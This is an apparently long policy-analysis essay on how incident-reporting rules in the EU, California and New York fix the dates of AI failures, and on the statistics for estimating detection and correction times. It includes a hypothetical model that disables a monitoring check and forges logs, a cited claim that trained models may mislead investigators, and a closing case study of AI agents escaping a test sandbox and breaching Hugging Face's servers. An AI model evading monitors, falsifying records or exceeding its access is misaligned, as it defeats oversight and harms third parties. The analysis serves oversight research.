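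The Commission has published a standard form for these reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies somewhat more willing to give an early date of onset, which is embarrassing because it shows how long they failed to notice the problem. They will still be tempted to give a later date, since a court or a journalist could draw conclusions from an early one.

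*Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* describes a separate draft form for high-risk systems, which the European Commission released with its guidance. Latham & Watkins call this form extensive, and it may well ask for more than the law does. But Article 73 does not list the contents of a report or refer to a standard form, and the Commission can change the draft before companies have to report in December 2027. Researchers can therefore count only on the dates that follow from the Act itself, and there are very few of these for high-risk systems.

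| Moment | High-risk systems, under Article 73 | General-purpose models, under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | No date required | Start date, or the best approximation |
| Detection | No date required, although awareness sets the deadline | No date required, although awareness sets the deadline |
| Containment | No date required | Perhaps the end date |
| Correction | Corrective action required, but no date | Perhaps the end date; regular reports may narrow it down |

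Both systems will have the filing date, because an authority knows when it receives a report. If a company met its deadline, it became aware of the incident no more than 2, 5, 10 or 15 days before filing, depending on which deadline applied. This gives a rough date of awareness even when the report omits it. The estimate fails for companies that report late, which may also be the ones that are slow to detect failures.

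Some failures will produce reports under both reporting systems. If a company sells a hiring tool built on its own general-purpose model, and the tool discriminates on a large scale, the company may have to report once as the provider of a high-risk system and once as the provider of the model. Both reports would go to the AI Office. They could give different dates of awareness without either being wrong, because the team that sells the tool might learn of the bias before the team that develops the model learns that the model caused it. An analyst would have to match the two reports to avoid counting the failure twice.

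The authorities could fill many of these gaps by asking companies for more information. The Omnibus gives the AI Office power to demand information about the high-risk systems it supervises, to order companies to keep data, and to fine those that give incorrect or misleading answers. The Office could ask every company that reports an incident for the dates of onset, detection, containment and correction. But the Commission does not seem to have made timing a priority so far. In its reported questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent incidents, it does not ask for dates. One question, according to Uuk, concerns reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A company will usually take longer to notice failures in a model that it cannot monitor well, but the Commission could measure this effect from the answers only if they included dates.

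## Deadlines and recorded dates in California and New York

A company that reports a critical safety incident in California or New York must give the state only one date, "the date of the critical safety incident." Neither state requires the company to say when it discovered the incident, stopped the harm or removed the cause. Follow-up reports are optional in both states. New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's and can start before the company is sure that an incident has occurred.

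### California's 15-day deadline

The reporting section of SB 53, as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, requires a frontier developer to report to Cal OES "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident." The law does not define discovery. Most kinds of critical safety incident require a death or an injury, so discovering a fault or a breach alone usually does not start the 15-day period.

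In the earlier example of stolen weights, a thief copied a model on 10 January 2028 and an engineer found evidence of the theft on 6 March. Suppose the thief then uses the model in an attack that injures someone on 4 February 2030, and the developer learns of the injury on 18 February. The developer detected the theft in March 2028 but discovered a critical safety incident only in February 2030, so its report is due on 5 March 2030. Treating the legal date of discovery as the date of detection would place detection 714 days too late.

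California also encourages developers to report incidents involving less powerful models, but does not require them to. New York's law has no such provision. Researchers would have to analyse these voluntary reports separately, since they would come only from companies willing to write them.

### The 24-hour rule

A developer that discovers that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Cal OES might qualify, but the developer does not have to choose it.

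Suppose an AI agent running on a frontier model escapes its operators' control in a warehouse, injures a worker with a robotic truck and is still driving the truck. The developer rightly calls the local police first, so the earliest outside record of what the developer knew is a police call log. The police do not have to ask for the items that Cal OES collects, and SB 53 does not require them to pass anything on to Cal OES.

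The developer probably must still file an ordinary report with Cal OES within 15 days. That duty covers "any critical safety incident" but is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, so a developer might argue that an urgent disclosure replaces the ordinary report. The argument seems weak, because a company can easily phone the police on the first day and file with Cal OES on the tenth. If a court accepted the argument, the state's central records could be missing the most dangerous incidents.

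California's 24-hour rule is also narrow, because the danger has to come from a critical safety incident, and most categories of incident require that some harm has already occurred. If a developer learns that a thief is preparing a first attack with its stolen model weights, the rule does not require the developer to warn anyone. New York's 24-hour rule uses the same wording.

### One date among four items

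Both laws require the state office to set up a reporting mechanism that includes the same four items:

1. The date of the critical safety incident.
2. The reasons it qualifies as one.
3. A short and plain statement describing it.
4. Whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

"The date" is ambiguous when an incident lasts for months. The developer with the stolen weights could truthfully enter 10 January 2028, when the thief copied them, or 4 February 2030, when the attack injured someone. Neither entry would show that the developer found the theft on 6 March 2028. The EU's Code of Practice calls for both a start date and an end date, or the best approximations. The state laws don't provide for approximate dates, which makes a fault that develops gradually hard to date.

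A careful developer may include the missing dates in its description, for example by writing that its security team found the intrusion on 6 March and closed the hole on 20 March. But a developer that wrote only that a thief had used stolen weights to injure someone would also have covered all four items. Companies that found a failure quickly have more reason to say when they found it, so an average of the volunteered dates would probably make detection look faster than it was.

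Cal OES may have put more questions on its form than the law requires. Its public page linking to the portal lists two kinds of submission, incident reports and summaries of risk assessments, but not the questions on the form. A developer could probably leave any extra questions blank, because the reporting section lets Cal OES adopt regulations to recognise equivalent federal rules but gives it no power to add to the required contents of a report.

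A developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report" in either state. If a company gives 1 May as the date of an incident and learns in July that the behaviour began in February, the reporting sections do not require it to correct the date. They also do not require it to tell the state when it has finished the repair. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires regular updates.

Federal rules could change what the states receive. Each state's office may designate a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and developers may then comply with that rule instead. They would still have to send New York copies of their federal reports. California's reporting section does not require copies, so Cal OES might not receive reports from developers that chose the federal option. If federal reports had to include the dates of discovery and repair,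 New York would obtain those dates without changing its own law.

### New York's 72-hour deadline

Either of two events can start the 72-hour reporting deadline in New York. The amended RAISE Act (S8828 in the Senate, A9449 in the Assembly; New York State Senate, 2026) requires a report within 72 hours of "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or of the developer "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred.

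The Act does not specify whether the deadline runs from reasonable belief that an incident occurred or from a determination that it did, if the two fall on different days. Presumably it runs from the earlier one. A developer that has determined that an incident occurred must already have had grounds to believe it, so the reasonable-belief deadline can never be the later one. If developers could wait for a determination, the reasonable-belief wording would have no effect.

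Summaries of New York's law often leave out the reasonable-belief standard. The governor's press release on signing the original Act, quoted in the New York Law Journal (2025), described reports "within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred." Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also mentions only the determination when it compares the Act with SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, however, lists reasonable belief among the protections that go beyond California's. The omission matters because a company can choose when to make a determination, whereas reasonable belief depends on what it has already learned.

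The Department of Financial Services, which houses the new AI office, already has a 72-hour rule for cybersecurity incidents at the firms it regulates. The 72 hours run from "determining" that an incident has occurred. Big I New York's *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a trade association for insurance agents, advises members that the time starts when their own office determines this, for example when technical staff confirm a hack. An AI developer could not safely follow the same advice, because it might have enough facts for a reasonable belief before anyone confirmed an incident.

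The short deadline helps with early warning but makes reports less reliable about when a failure began. Three days after first suspecting an incident, a developer may still be working out which version of the model caused it. New York does not require updates, so an early guess about the date could remain in the state's records permanently.

### What New York's new office can require

The amended Act lets New York's office, DIGIT, adopt rules and consider further reporting requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information." DIGIT could require a second report with the dates of discovery, containment and correction without new legislation. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out that New York's regulators can make rules directly, whereas California relies on recommendations to its legislature to update the law's definitions.

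DIGIT does not seem to have published any rules or an incident form by early December 2026. It made its first full-time hire only in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Its portal, which requires a login, opened for registration on 10 November, according to *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The Department of Financial Services says the public will be able to report incidents once the law is in effect, so some kind of form should appear around 1 January 2027.

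Registration could make missing dates easier to obtain. Each large frontier developer must give DIGIT three contacts responsible for receiving inquiries about the Act. An official who reads a report without a discovery date would know whom to call, although the Act sets no deadline for an answer.

### Who decides when a company discovered an incident

In practice the company decides first, and an outsider may never check its decision. The earlier case of a model that deceived its developer during internal work shows how much discretion this gives the company. Suppose the model disables a monitoring check on 1 May 2028 and hides this with false log entries. An engineer finds the false entries on 22 May. On 30 May the safety team confirms that the model wrote them to conceal the change. On 12 June a committee concludes that the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, as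 the law requires for this kind of incident. The developer finishes the repair on 30 June.

The company could defend any of three dates as the date of discovery:

| Date treated as discovery | California deadline | Apparent detection time | Apparent correction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May, when the engineer finds the false entries | 6 June | 21 days | 39 days |
| 30 May, when the safety team confirms the deception | 14 June | 29 days | 31 days |
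| 12 June, when the committee reaches its conclusion | 27 June | 42 days | 18 days |

The company first recognised the failure on 22 May, so the detection time was 21 days. But a lawyer could reasonably argue that the company did not discover a critical safety incident until the committee met. In New York, the deadline would be 15 June if counted from the determination on 12 June, or 2 June if the findings of 30 May already established a reasonable belief. DIGIT could argue for 2 June even if the committee had never met.

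Recording a later discovery date gives the company more time to investigate before it has to tell the government, and protects it from an accusation of late filing. It also makes the repair look faster but detection look slower, so a company that wants to seem vigilant might prefer the earlier date, 22 May. The legal incentive is probably stronger, since the law penalises a company for reporting late but not for being slow to notice. The fault lasted 60 days whichever date the company chooses, so total duration is more reliable than detection time or repair time, if the dates of onset and correction are right.

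A company can also put off the decision. If nobody schedules the committee meeting, the company makes no determination, and in California it can maintain that it has not discovered an incident. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the RAISE Act gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. Managers have an obvious conflict if they decide when the company knew of an incident and would also take the blame for a late report.

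Matias and Zhang also warn that AI models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, have an incentive to mislead incident investigators. In the deception case, the developer relies on logs that the model may have falsified to date the onset to 1 May. If the model had disabled the check in April and altered the April log entries too, the developer could report the wrong month in good faith.

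Sometimes the first people to notice a failure do not work for the developer. Matias and Zhang point out that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have difficulty observing incidents. A hospital might recognise a dangerous fault in such a model months before the developer hears of it. The EU requires organisations that use high-risk systems to tell the provider about serious incidents, but the reporting duties in California and New York bind only frontier developers. Those developers need not report what the hospital knew or how long the news took to reach them.

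### Whether penalties and whistleblowers keep the dates honest

Penalties limit companies' freedom to choose which dates they report. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for false and misleading statements, according to McGuireWoods (2025). New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and failing to report an incident as required is a violation. On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, EconoTimes reported. A company would risk these penalties if internal messages showed that managers had discussed an incident for three months before its reported discovery date.

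The fines are small. Both states reserve them for large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue. Bad publicity and a lengthy investigation would probably cost more. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but these provisions set no civil penalty for failing to do so.

A violation may be hard to prove because a report does not have to state when the company discovered the incident. Prosecutors would have to establish the date from messages, logs and testimony. New York requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), but the Act has no similar rule for records that would show when a company learned of an incident.

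The ban on false statements is also of limited use here. New York's ban covers statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that leaves out the discovery date has made no statement about it. A company that gives 12 June because its lawyers advised that only the committee's conclusion counts could plausibly rely on the exception.

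Whistleblowers could supply the evidence that prosecutors lack. SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who report problems and requires developers to maintain internal reporting processes. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York would have to rely on other laws' protections, which the Act leaves in place. An engineer who kept a message dated 22 May could expose a company that claimed to have known nothing until August. But the engineer may never see the confidential report, so may not know that the company gave a misleading date. The engineer might also accept that the company needed until 12 June to decide whether the episode was reportable.

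Other filings offer some protection against developers recording a later date than the true one. If a developer told New York on 2 June that it reasonably believed an incident had occurred, it could hardly tell California that it did not know until 12 June. DIGIT may share reports with other government bodies, so officials could compare the two. Members of the public can also file reports in both states, which might show that someone outside the company knew about a problem earlier. But the offices do not have to review these public reports, and a user's report does not prove that the developer knew.

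Penalties and whistleblowers will probably deter companies from moving a date by several months, but not by two or three weeks. An error of that size matters little if a failure went unnoticed for a year. But if a company noticed a failure after two days and recorded a discovery date three weeks too late, the detection time would appear to be 23 days instead of two.

### The dates compared

The table compares what companies must report under the two state laws and the two European schemes. The entries for general-purpose models apply to companies that follow the Code of Practice.

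| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline runs from | Awareness of the serious incident | Awareness that the model was involved | Discovery of the critical safety incident | Determination or reasonable belief, presumably whichever is earlier |
| Time allowed | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; also 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if danger is imminent | 72 hours; also 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if danger is imminent |
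| Onset | No date required | Start date, or the best approximation | Perhaps the date of the incident | Perhaps the date of the incident |
| Detection | No date required | No date required | No date required | No date required |
| Containment | No date required | Perhaps the end date | No date required | No date required |
| Correction | No date required | Perhaps the end date; regular reports may narrow it down | No date required | No date required |
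| Filing | Known to the authority on receipt | Known to the AI Office on receipt | Known to Cal OES on receipt | Known to DIGIT on receipt |
| Later reports | A complete report if the first was incomplete, with no deadline | At least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution | Optional | Optional, unless DIGIT makes a rule requiring them |

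## What can be calculated from the dates

None of the laws requires a company to state when it detected a failure. But if a report correctly states when the failure began, a reader can work out a range for the detection time from the filing date and the legal deadline. Combining many reports is harder, because reports of the slowest cases arrive last and some repairs do not work.

### A range for each failure

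Let I be the date of onset, R the date of the report and d the number of days the law allows between detection and report. A company cannot report a failure before detecting it, so it detected the failure by R. If it met its deadline, it detected the failure no more than d days before R. It also cannot have detected the failure before onset. The detection time therefore lies between two limits:

max(0, R − I − d) ≤ detection time ≤ R − I

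Suppose a failure begins on 1 March and the company reports it on 31 March, 30 days later. Under California's 15-day rule, the detection time was between 15 and 30 days. Under New York's 72-hour rule, it was between 27 and 30 days, if the company detected the failure on the day it determined that an incident had occurred.

| Time from onset to report | Detection time under California's rule | Detection time under New York's rule |
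|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0 to 5 days | 2 to 5 days |
| 30 days | 15 to 30 days | 27 to 30 days |
| 200 days | 185 to 200 days | 197 to 200 days |

The range of possible detection times is never wider than the reporting deadline, so the method works best for failures that went unnoticed for months. Whether a company took 185 or 200 days to notice a fault matters little when judging its monitoring. But if California receives a report five days after a fault began, the company may have noticed the fault immediately or only on the fifth day. Developers who want to show that step-by-step release works would point to short detection times, which California's dates measure least precisely relative to their length.

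*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) advises against using the middle of each range, because doing so can bias the results. The guide is about delays such as the time from infection to symptoms, but the same problem arises here. Suppose a company notices a fault after two days and files on the last day California allows, 17 days after onset. The range is 2 to 17 days, and its midpoint of 9.5 days is almost five times the true figure.

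If a company reports the same failure in both states, the two reports together may narrow the range of possible detection times. Suppose the failure began on 1 March and the company told New York on 20 March and California on 31 March. The New York report implies a detection time of 16 to 19 days and the California report 15 to 30 days, so both can be right only if detection took 16 to 19 days. If the company had instead told California on 10 April, that report would imply 25 to 40 days, which does not overlap with New York's range. The company must then have filed late in at least one state, counted the two deadlines from different events, or given a wrong date, and an official could ask the company which it was.

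### How the range can be wrong

The formula assumes that the deadline runs from detection. In the earlier case of the deceptive model, the deception began on 1 May and an engineer found it on 22 May, but a committee did not judge it reportable until 12 June. If the developer had reported it to New York on 15 June, the formula would have given a detection time of 42 to 45 days, when the true figure was 21 days. The upper limit is still correct, because detection took no more than 45 days, but the lower limit is the time from the start of the deception to the committee's decision.

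Late filing also makes the lower limit unreliable. Suppose a company notices a fault on 5 March, four days after onset, but does not report it to California until 30 September. The formula gives a detection time of 198 to 213 days instead of four. If some companies file late by an unknown amount, the only safe lower limit is zero.

Late filing was common in the much larger reporting system for medical devices. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study of 4.4 million reports that manufacturers sent to the US Food and Drug Administration, under a rule that allows 30 days. Of the 3.7 million reports with usable dates, 16% were late, and two thirds of those arrived after more than 180 days. The researchers could measure lateness because manufacturers gave the date when they learned of each event. Reports under the state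 AI laws need not include that date, so an outsider could not tell late filing from slow detection. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. Few companies train frontier models, so one that habitually filed late could distort a large share of the data.

A wrong date of onset can make both limits wrong. The company in the hiring example filed its report 54 days after onset. With a 15-day deadline, the formula gives 39 to 54 days, which includes the true figure of 42. But if the company had reported the onset as 20 March, when a qualified applicant first missed out on a job because of the tool, the formula would have given 20 to 35 days, which is too short.

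An approximate date is safer than a wrong one, as long as analysts treat it as approximate. If the company had written only "March," the fault could have begun on any day that month, and the detection time would have been between 9 and 54 days. Vague dates are common in existing records. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 9,001 AI incidents, found a date for the start of the harm in only 4,276 of them. Where the record gave only a month or a year, the researchers used its first day. This is reasonable for putting incidents in order, but it could add up to 30 days to a calculated detection time when only the month is known, and almost a year when only the year is known.

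### Failures that nobody has reported yet

Even if every report is accurate, an average calculated too early will be too short. Suppose two failures begin on each day of a year, 730 in all. Companies report one of each pair after 10 days and the other after 300, so the average time from onset to report is 155 days.

A researcher collects the reports on the last day of the year. Companies have reported the fast cases that began in the first 355 days, but only the slow cases that began in the first 65. The average for these 420 reports is

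(355 × 10 + 65 × 300) / 420 ≈ 55 days.

This problem, which statisticians call right truncation, occurs when a case is detected or reported too late to be included in the researcher's data. In this example, waiting another 300 days solves it, because companies have then reported all 730 failures, and the average is 155 days.

Right truncation can make companies seem to be finding failures faster when they aren't. Suppose companies are no faster at finding failures in the second year than in the first. Among the failures found by the end of the second year, those that began in the first year took an average of 155 days to find, and those that began in the second took 55. A chart of these figures would show companies finding failures almost three times as fast in the second year, and a developer could publish it in good faith as evidence that step-by-step release is working.

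Grouping failures by the year of the report avoids this illusion only while the number of failures is steady. If failures double every year, the slow reports arriving today are about failures that began when there were fewer of them, so fast reports outnumber slow ones. With the same delays of 10 and 300 days, the delays in arriving reports would average about 116 days. Charniga and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the date of the first event, which here is the onset, and then correcting for right truncation.

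The oldest failures recorded under a new reporting law may make companies look slower than they are. New York's reporting duty begins on 1 January 2027, so a failure that began in March 2026 can enter the state's records only if the developer took at least nine months to notice or report it. Failures from the same month that developers handled quickly will be missing. The newest failures in the records may make companies look too fast, because failures that take longer to notice or report will not have been recorded yet.

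Right truncation can have a large effect on estimates of delay in medical data. Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases*, studied 64 French patients who developed lymphoma after taking a class of anti-inflammatory drugs. They estimated the average time from the start of treatment to the onset of lymphoma with and without a correction for right truncation, and the two estimates differed by at least 58 weeks.

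### Correcting for right truncation

The basic correction is to compare delays only among failures that began early enough for even the slowest reports to have arrived. In the invented data, a failure that began in the first 65 days would be in the records whether its report took 10 days or 300. There are 130 such failures, and half of them took 300 days to report. Applying that share to the whole year gives the correct average delay of 155 days.

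*Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) describes a general version of this method. For each length of delay, the method counts only the cases that began early enough for a delay that long to be visible. It requires no assumption about how common long and short delays are.

But no such method can find delays longer than the period of observation. Suppose there were another 365 failures that year, and companies reported each of them after 500 days. None of these reports would have arrived by the end of the year, so the researcher would have the same 420 reports and calculate the same corrected average of 155 days, when the true average would be 270 days.

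To estimate delays too long to have been observed yet, researchers have to assume that delays follow some mathematical curve. Seaman and colleagues tested this on data from 304 people in the UK who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. The average time from first symptoms to death was 7.1 days in the sample. After correction, one type of curve gave averages between 19 and 36 days, depending on the method. Among patients who would eventually die, the estimated share who survived at least 30 days ranged from 21% to 88% across all the models they tried. Estimates from early data on AI failures could vary just as widely, even if the curves fit the reported cases well.

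Leroy and colleagues ran simulations to test when a correction based on an assumed curve works. In the simplest version, when the observation period was long enough to include 80% of all delays, 100 cases gave an almost unbiased estimate of how quickly reactions appeared. When it covered only 25%, the corrected estimate was on average about 60% too fast, and the uncorrected one was about eleven times too fast. The researchers also knew which type of curve had produced their simulated data, but nobody knows this for AI failures.

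Epidemiologists use a related method to estimate how many cases are still to be reported. If half of all past AI failures were reported to the authorities within a month, an analyst could double the count for failures that began a month ago. According to *Potential adjustment methodology for missing data and reporting delay*, a study of HIV records in Europe, analysts cannot estimate delays that change arbitrarily over time, so they have to add an assumption, for example that the delays stay the same.

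Assuming that delays will match past ones is a serious weakness if the aim is to learn whether companies are getting faster. Suppose officials have 20 reports of failures that began in November, and past experience suggests that another 20 are on the way. If companies have improved their monitoring and already reported everything, the correction adds 20 failures that do not exist and hides the improvement. Officials would have to wait to see whether more reports arrived.

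Correcting for delays also does not recover cases that never enter the records. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles in a database built largely from news reports, where the average reporting delay was 170 days. It compared the monthly counts with the collisions that companies must report to California's motor vehicle department. The database had at most four incidents a month, while the department had up to 22, and the two series were only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 is a perfect match). Shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to no more than 0.199, so late reporting was not the main reason for the mismatch.

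### Combining ranges

The deadline formula gives only a range for each detection time. Statisticians call such data interval-censored and usually combine the ranges with the Turnbull estimator, which Bruce Turnbull published in 1976. It finds the set of proportions that makes the observed ranges most probable.

Suppose four reports give detection times of 0 to 10 days, 15 to 30 days, 27 to 30 days and 185 to 200 days. The estimator assigns a quarter of failures to 0 to 10 days, half to 27 to 30 days and a quarter to 185 to 200 days. It puts the second failure between 27 and 30 days because that period fits both the second and third reports, but the company could have detected that failure on day 16. With so few reports, the estimate looks more precise than it is.

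More reports would improve the estimates only slowly. *Fast approximations of pseudo-observations in the context of right-censoring and interval-censoring* (2021) explains that the error of the Turnbull estimator generally shrinks with roughly the cube root of the number of cases. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many reports, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average of exact values. The estimator also gives only the share of cases in each range. *Semiparametric estimation of GLMs with interval-censored covariates via an augmented Turnbull estimator* (2026) notes that the data do not determine how cases are distributed within a range.

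Correction times are even less certain, because the detection date and the correction date can both be known only as ranges. Suppose the hiring company had also built the general-purpose model inside its tool and followed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires an update at least every four weeks. It filed its first report on 24 April, 54 days after onset. On 22 May (day 82) it reported that the repair was unfinished, and on 19 June (day 110) that it was complete. The company detected the fault between day 39 and day 54 and corrected it between day 82 and day 110, so the reports place the correction time between 28 days (82 − 54) and 71 days (110 − 39), compared with a true figure of 50 days.

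The fault lasted between 82 and 110 days, whatever the date of detection. That range indicates how long users faced a faulty model, but not whether the company was slow to notice the fault or slow to repair it.

### Repairs that are still unfinished

Leaving out unfinished repairs makes correction look too fast, because difficult repairs are more likely to be unfinished. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method in medical research, can include them. Suppose a regulator has records of five failures:

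| Failure | Days since detection | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Corrected |
| B | 20 | Corrected |
| C | 30 | Still open when last reported |
| D | 60 | Corrected |
| E | 90 | Still open when last reported |

The median for the three corrected failures is 20 days. The Kaplan-Meier estimator instead calculates what share of failures was still uncorrected on each day:

1. On day 10 the company corrects one of five failures, so 4/5 remain.
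2. On day 20 it corrects one of the four that are left, so the share falls to 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/5.
3. After day 30 failure C leaves the calculation, because nobody knows what happened to it next.
4. On day 60 the company corrects one of the two that are left, so the share falls to 3/5 × 1/2 = 3/10.

The share first falls below half on day 60, so the estimated median is 60 days. That is three times the median for the corrected failures alone. The regulator cannot calculate the average without further assumptions, because failure E might stay open for years.

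The estimator assumes that open cases are as likely to be fixed as other cases that have lasted as long. If companies stop sending updates when a repair goes badly, the estimate will make repairs look faster than they are. The estimator also needs a record of when each fault was last known to be open. Where follow-up reports are optional, as in California and New York, officials might not know whether a company that sends no updates has finished its repair.

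Regulators could use the ordinary Kaplan-Meier estimator for correction times, because an unfinished repair is in the records with its final date missing. They would need methods for truncated data to estimate detection times, because undetected failures are not in the records at all. Charniga and colleagues emphasise that the ordinary estimator does not correct for this problem, called right truncation.

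### What a few cases can show

Even five cases can give a range for the median detection time, though often a very wide one. If the cases are drawn independently and at random from all failures, each is equally likely to fall above or below the true median. The range from the shortest to the longest detection time misses the median only if all five cases fall on the same side of it, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)^5 = 1/16. The range therefore contains the true median about 94% of the time.

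If the exact detection times in five cases were 4, 9, 30, 70 and 200 days, a researcher could say with about 94% confidence that the median lies between 4 and 200 days. That range would be too wide to show whether developers usually find faults before their next release. With 20 cases, the researcher could leave out the five shortest and the five longest times, and the remaining range would still cover the median about 96% of the time.

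Studying rare, slow cases takes more data than estimating the median. The chance that five random cases include none of the slowest tenth of failures is 0.9^5, or about 59%. It takes 29 cases to bring that chance below 5%. This seriously limits safety research because one failure that lasts a year could do more damage than many that last a day.

A few reports can be enough to show a large change. If all five failures from one year took longer to detect than all five from the next, chance alone would produce that result only once in 252 times. But right truncation could easily produce it, because slow cases from the second year might not have been reported yet. The researcher would have to wait until those cases had time to appear.

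These calculations also assume that the cases are independent and represent failures in general. Five reports of the same fault in one model may provide little more information than one report. Because of the harm requirement, even a large number of reports would not represent failures in general.

An average detection time can also mislead if it combines different types of failure. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies 50 failures of AI language systems, 14 of them composites based on company experience. It gives detection times of about six minutes to eight hours for infrastructure failures, such as a server running out of memory, but months for failures in the systems meant to measure performance. An average of the two would describe neither, and would fall if companies reported more server problems, even if they detected failures no faster. Calculating a separate average for each type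 avoids this but leaves fewer cases in each.

### Closed cases and complete corrections

A company can close a case without removing the cause. *Quality analysis of manufacturer's incident reports regarding medical devices* found that manufacturers closed most cases within two months but answered the question about similar incidents with a similar root cause in only about 56% of final reports. Without that answer, a regulator can't easily tell whether a new incident is a separate problem or a sign that an earlier repair failed.

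Suppose the hiring company's retrained model of 1 June no longer marks down applicants who mention parental leave, but still marks down those with a gap of several months in their work history, many of whom took parental leave. An engineer discovers this on 1 September, and the company removes the cause on 1 October.

If the company files this as a new failure, the records will show correction times of 50 and 30 days, an average of 40. But if both problems have the same cause, there was one failure, and correcting it took 172 days, from 12 April to 1 October. A company whose repairs keep failing could therefore look faster than one that takes 60 days to make a lasting repair.

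Engineering records can have a similar problem because engineers often measure time to mitigation, which may mean only containment. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of real production incidents, measures mitigation time from onset. In the original hiring example, that would give 43 days, which is close to the 50-day correction time only by coincidence.

Checking whether a fault returns is a better test of correction, but the result depends on how much people use the system. Suppose a fault used to appear about once in 10,000 applications. If the repair did nothing, there is still about a 37% chance that the fault won't appear in the next 10,000 applications, and about a 5% chance that it won't appear in the next 30,000. A tool that handles 1,000 applications a day reaches 30,000 in a month, but one that handles 50 a day needs about 20 months.

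Incident reports would therefore need figures on use as well as dates. Abraham and colleagues had such figures for self-driving cars because California requires companies to report the miles they drive. The state laws and the Code of Practice do not require comparable figures in incident reports. Abraham and colleagues also point out that a safeguard can stop working, so a controlled problem can return. A regulator could record this by reopening the original case and keeping its first detection date.

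The regulator would also have to allow for how long a returning fault can go unnoticed. The original hiring fault ran for 42 days before anyone at the company recognised it. If the company monitors its repaired tool no better than before, a month without complaints is weak evidence that the fault has gone.

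## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies and a team of outside investigators have published dated accounts, so the breach is a good test of whether anyone can measure detection and correction times for a real failure. OpenAI's detection time ranges from almost zero to 91 days, depending on which events count as onset and detection. The California office that receives incident reports says the breach did not have to be reported.

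### The dates

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on 21 July and explained that it had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. That first post did not give the date the breach began or the date anyone at the company noticed it. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) still listed among the unknowns when OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

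Most of the missing dates are in a later technical report by OpenAI, which lists events to the minute. The table combines that report with Hugging Face's accounts.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write a file of their own to an internal software server, the first known case |
| 26 May | Agents use the server to get internet access they were not meant to have; around the same time, an internal team notices some of this activity |
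| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find the compromise and take the server offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through a different flaw |
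| 11 July | Agents first extract confidential data from Hugging Face's production servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model carried it out |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting ExploitGym down |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its own investigation to the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

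The accounts differ on small points, such as the date OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report gives 17 July, when OpenAI asked as a customer whether the attack had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. A one-day difference hardly matters when a failure lasted weeks, though it would if the failure had lasted only two days.

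Hugging Face seems to have detected the intrusion about two days after the agents first extracted data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says only that the detection happened "earlier this week." noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the agents' last recorded action at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. If "this week" began on Monday, Hugging Face detected the intrusion between midnight and 14:14 that day, 43 to 58 hours after the first extraction. Several of its security tools had produced alerts before then, but the alerts were not given a high enough priority and nobody connected them in time.

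### What outside investigators could check

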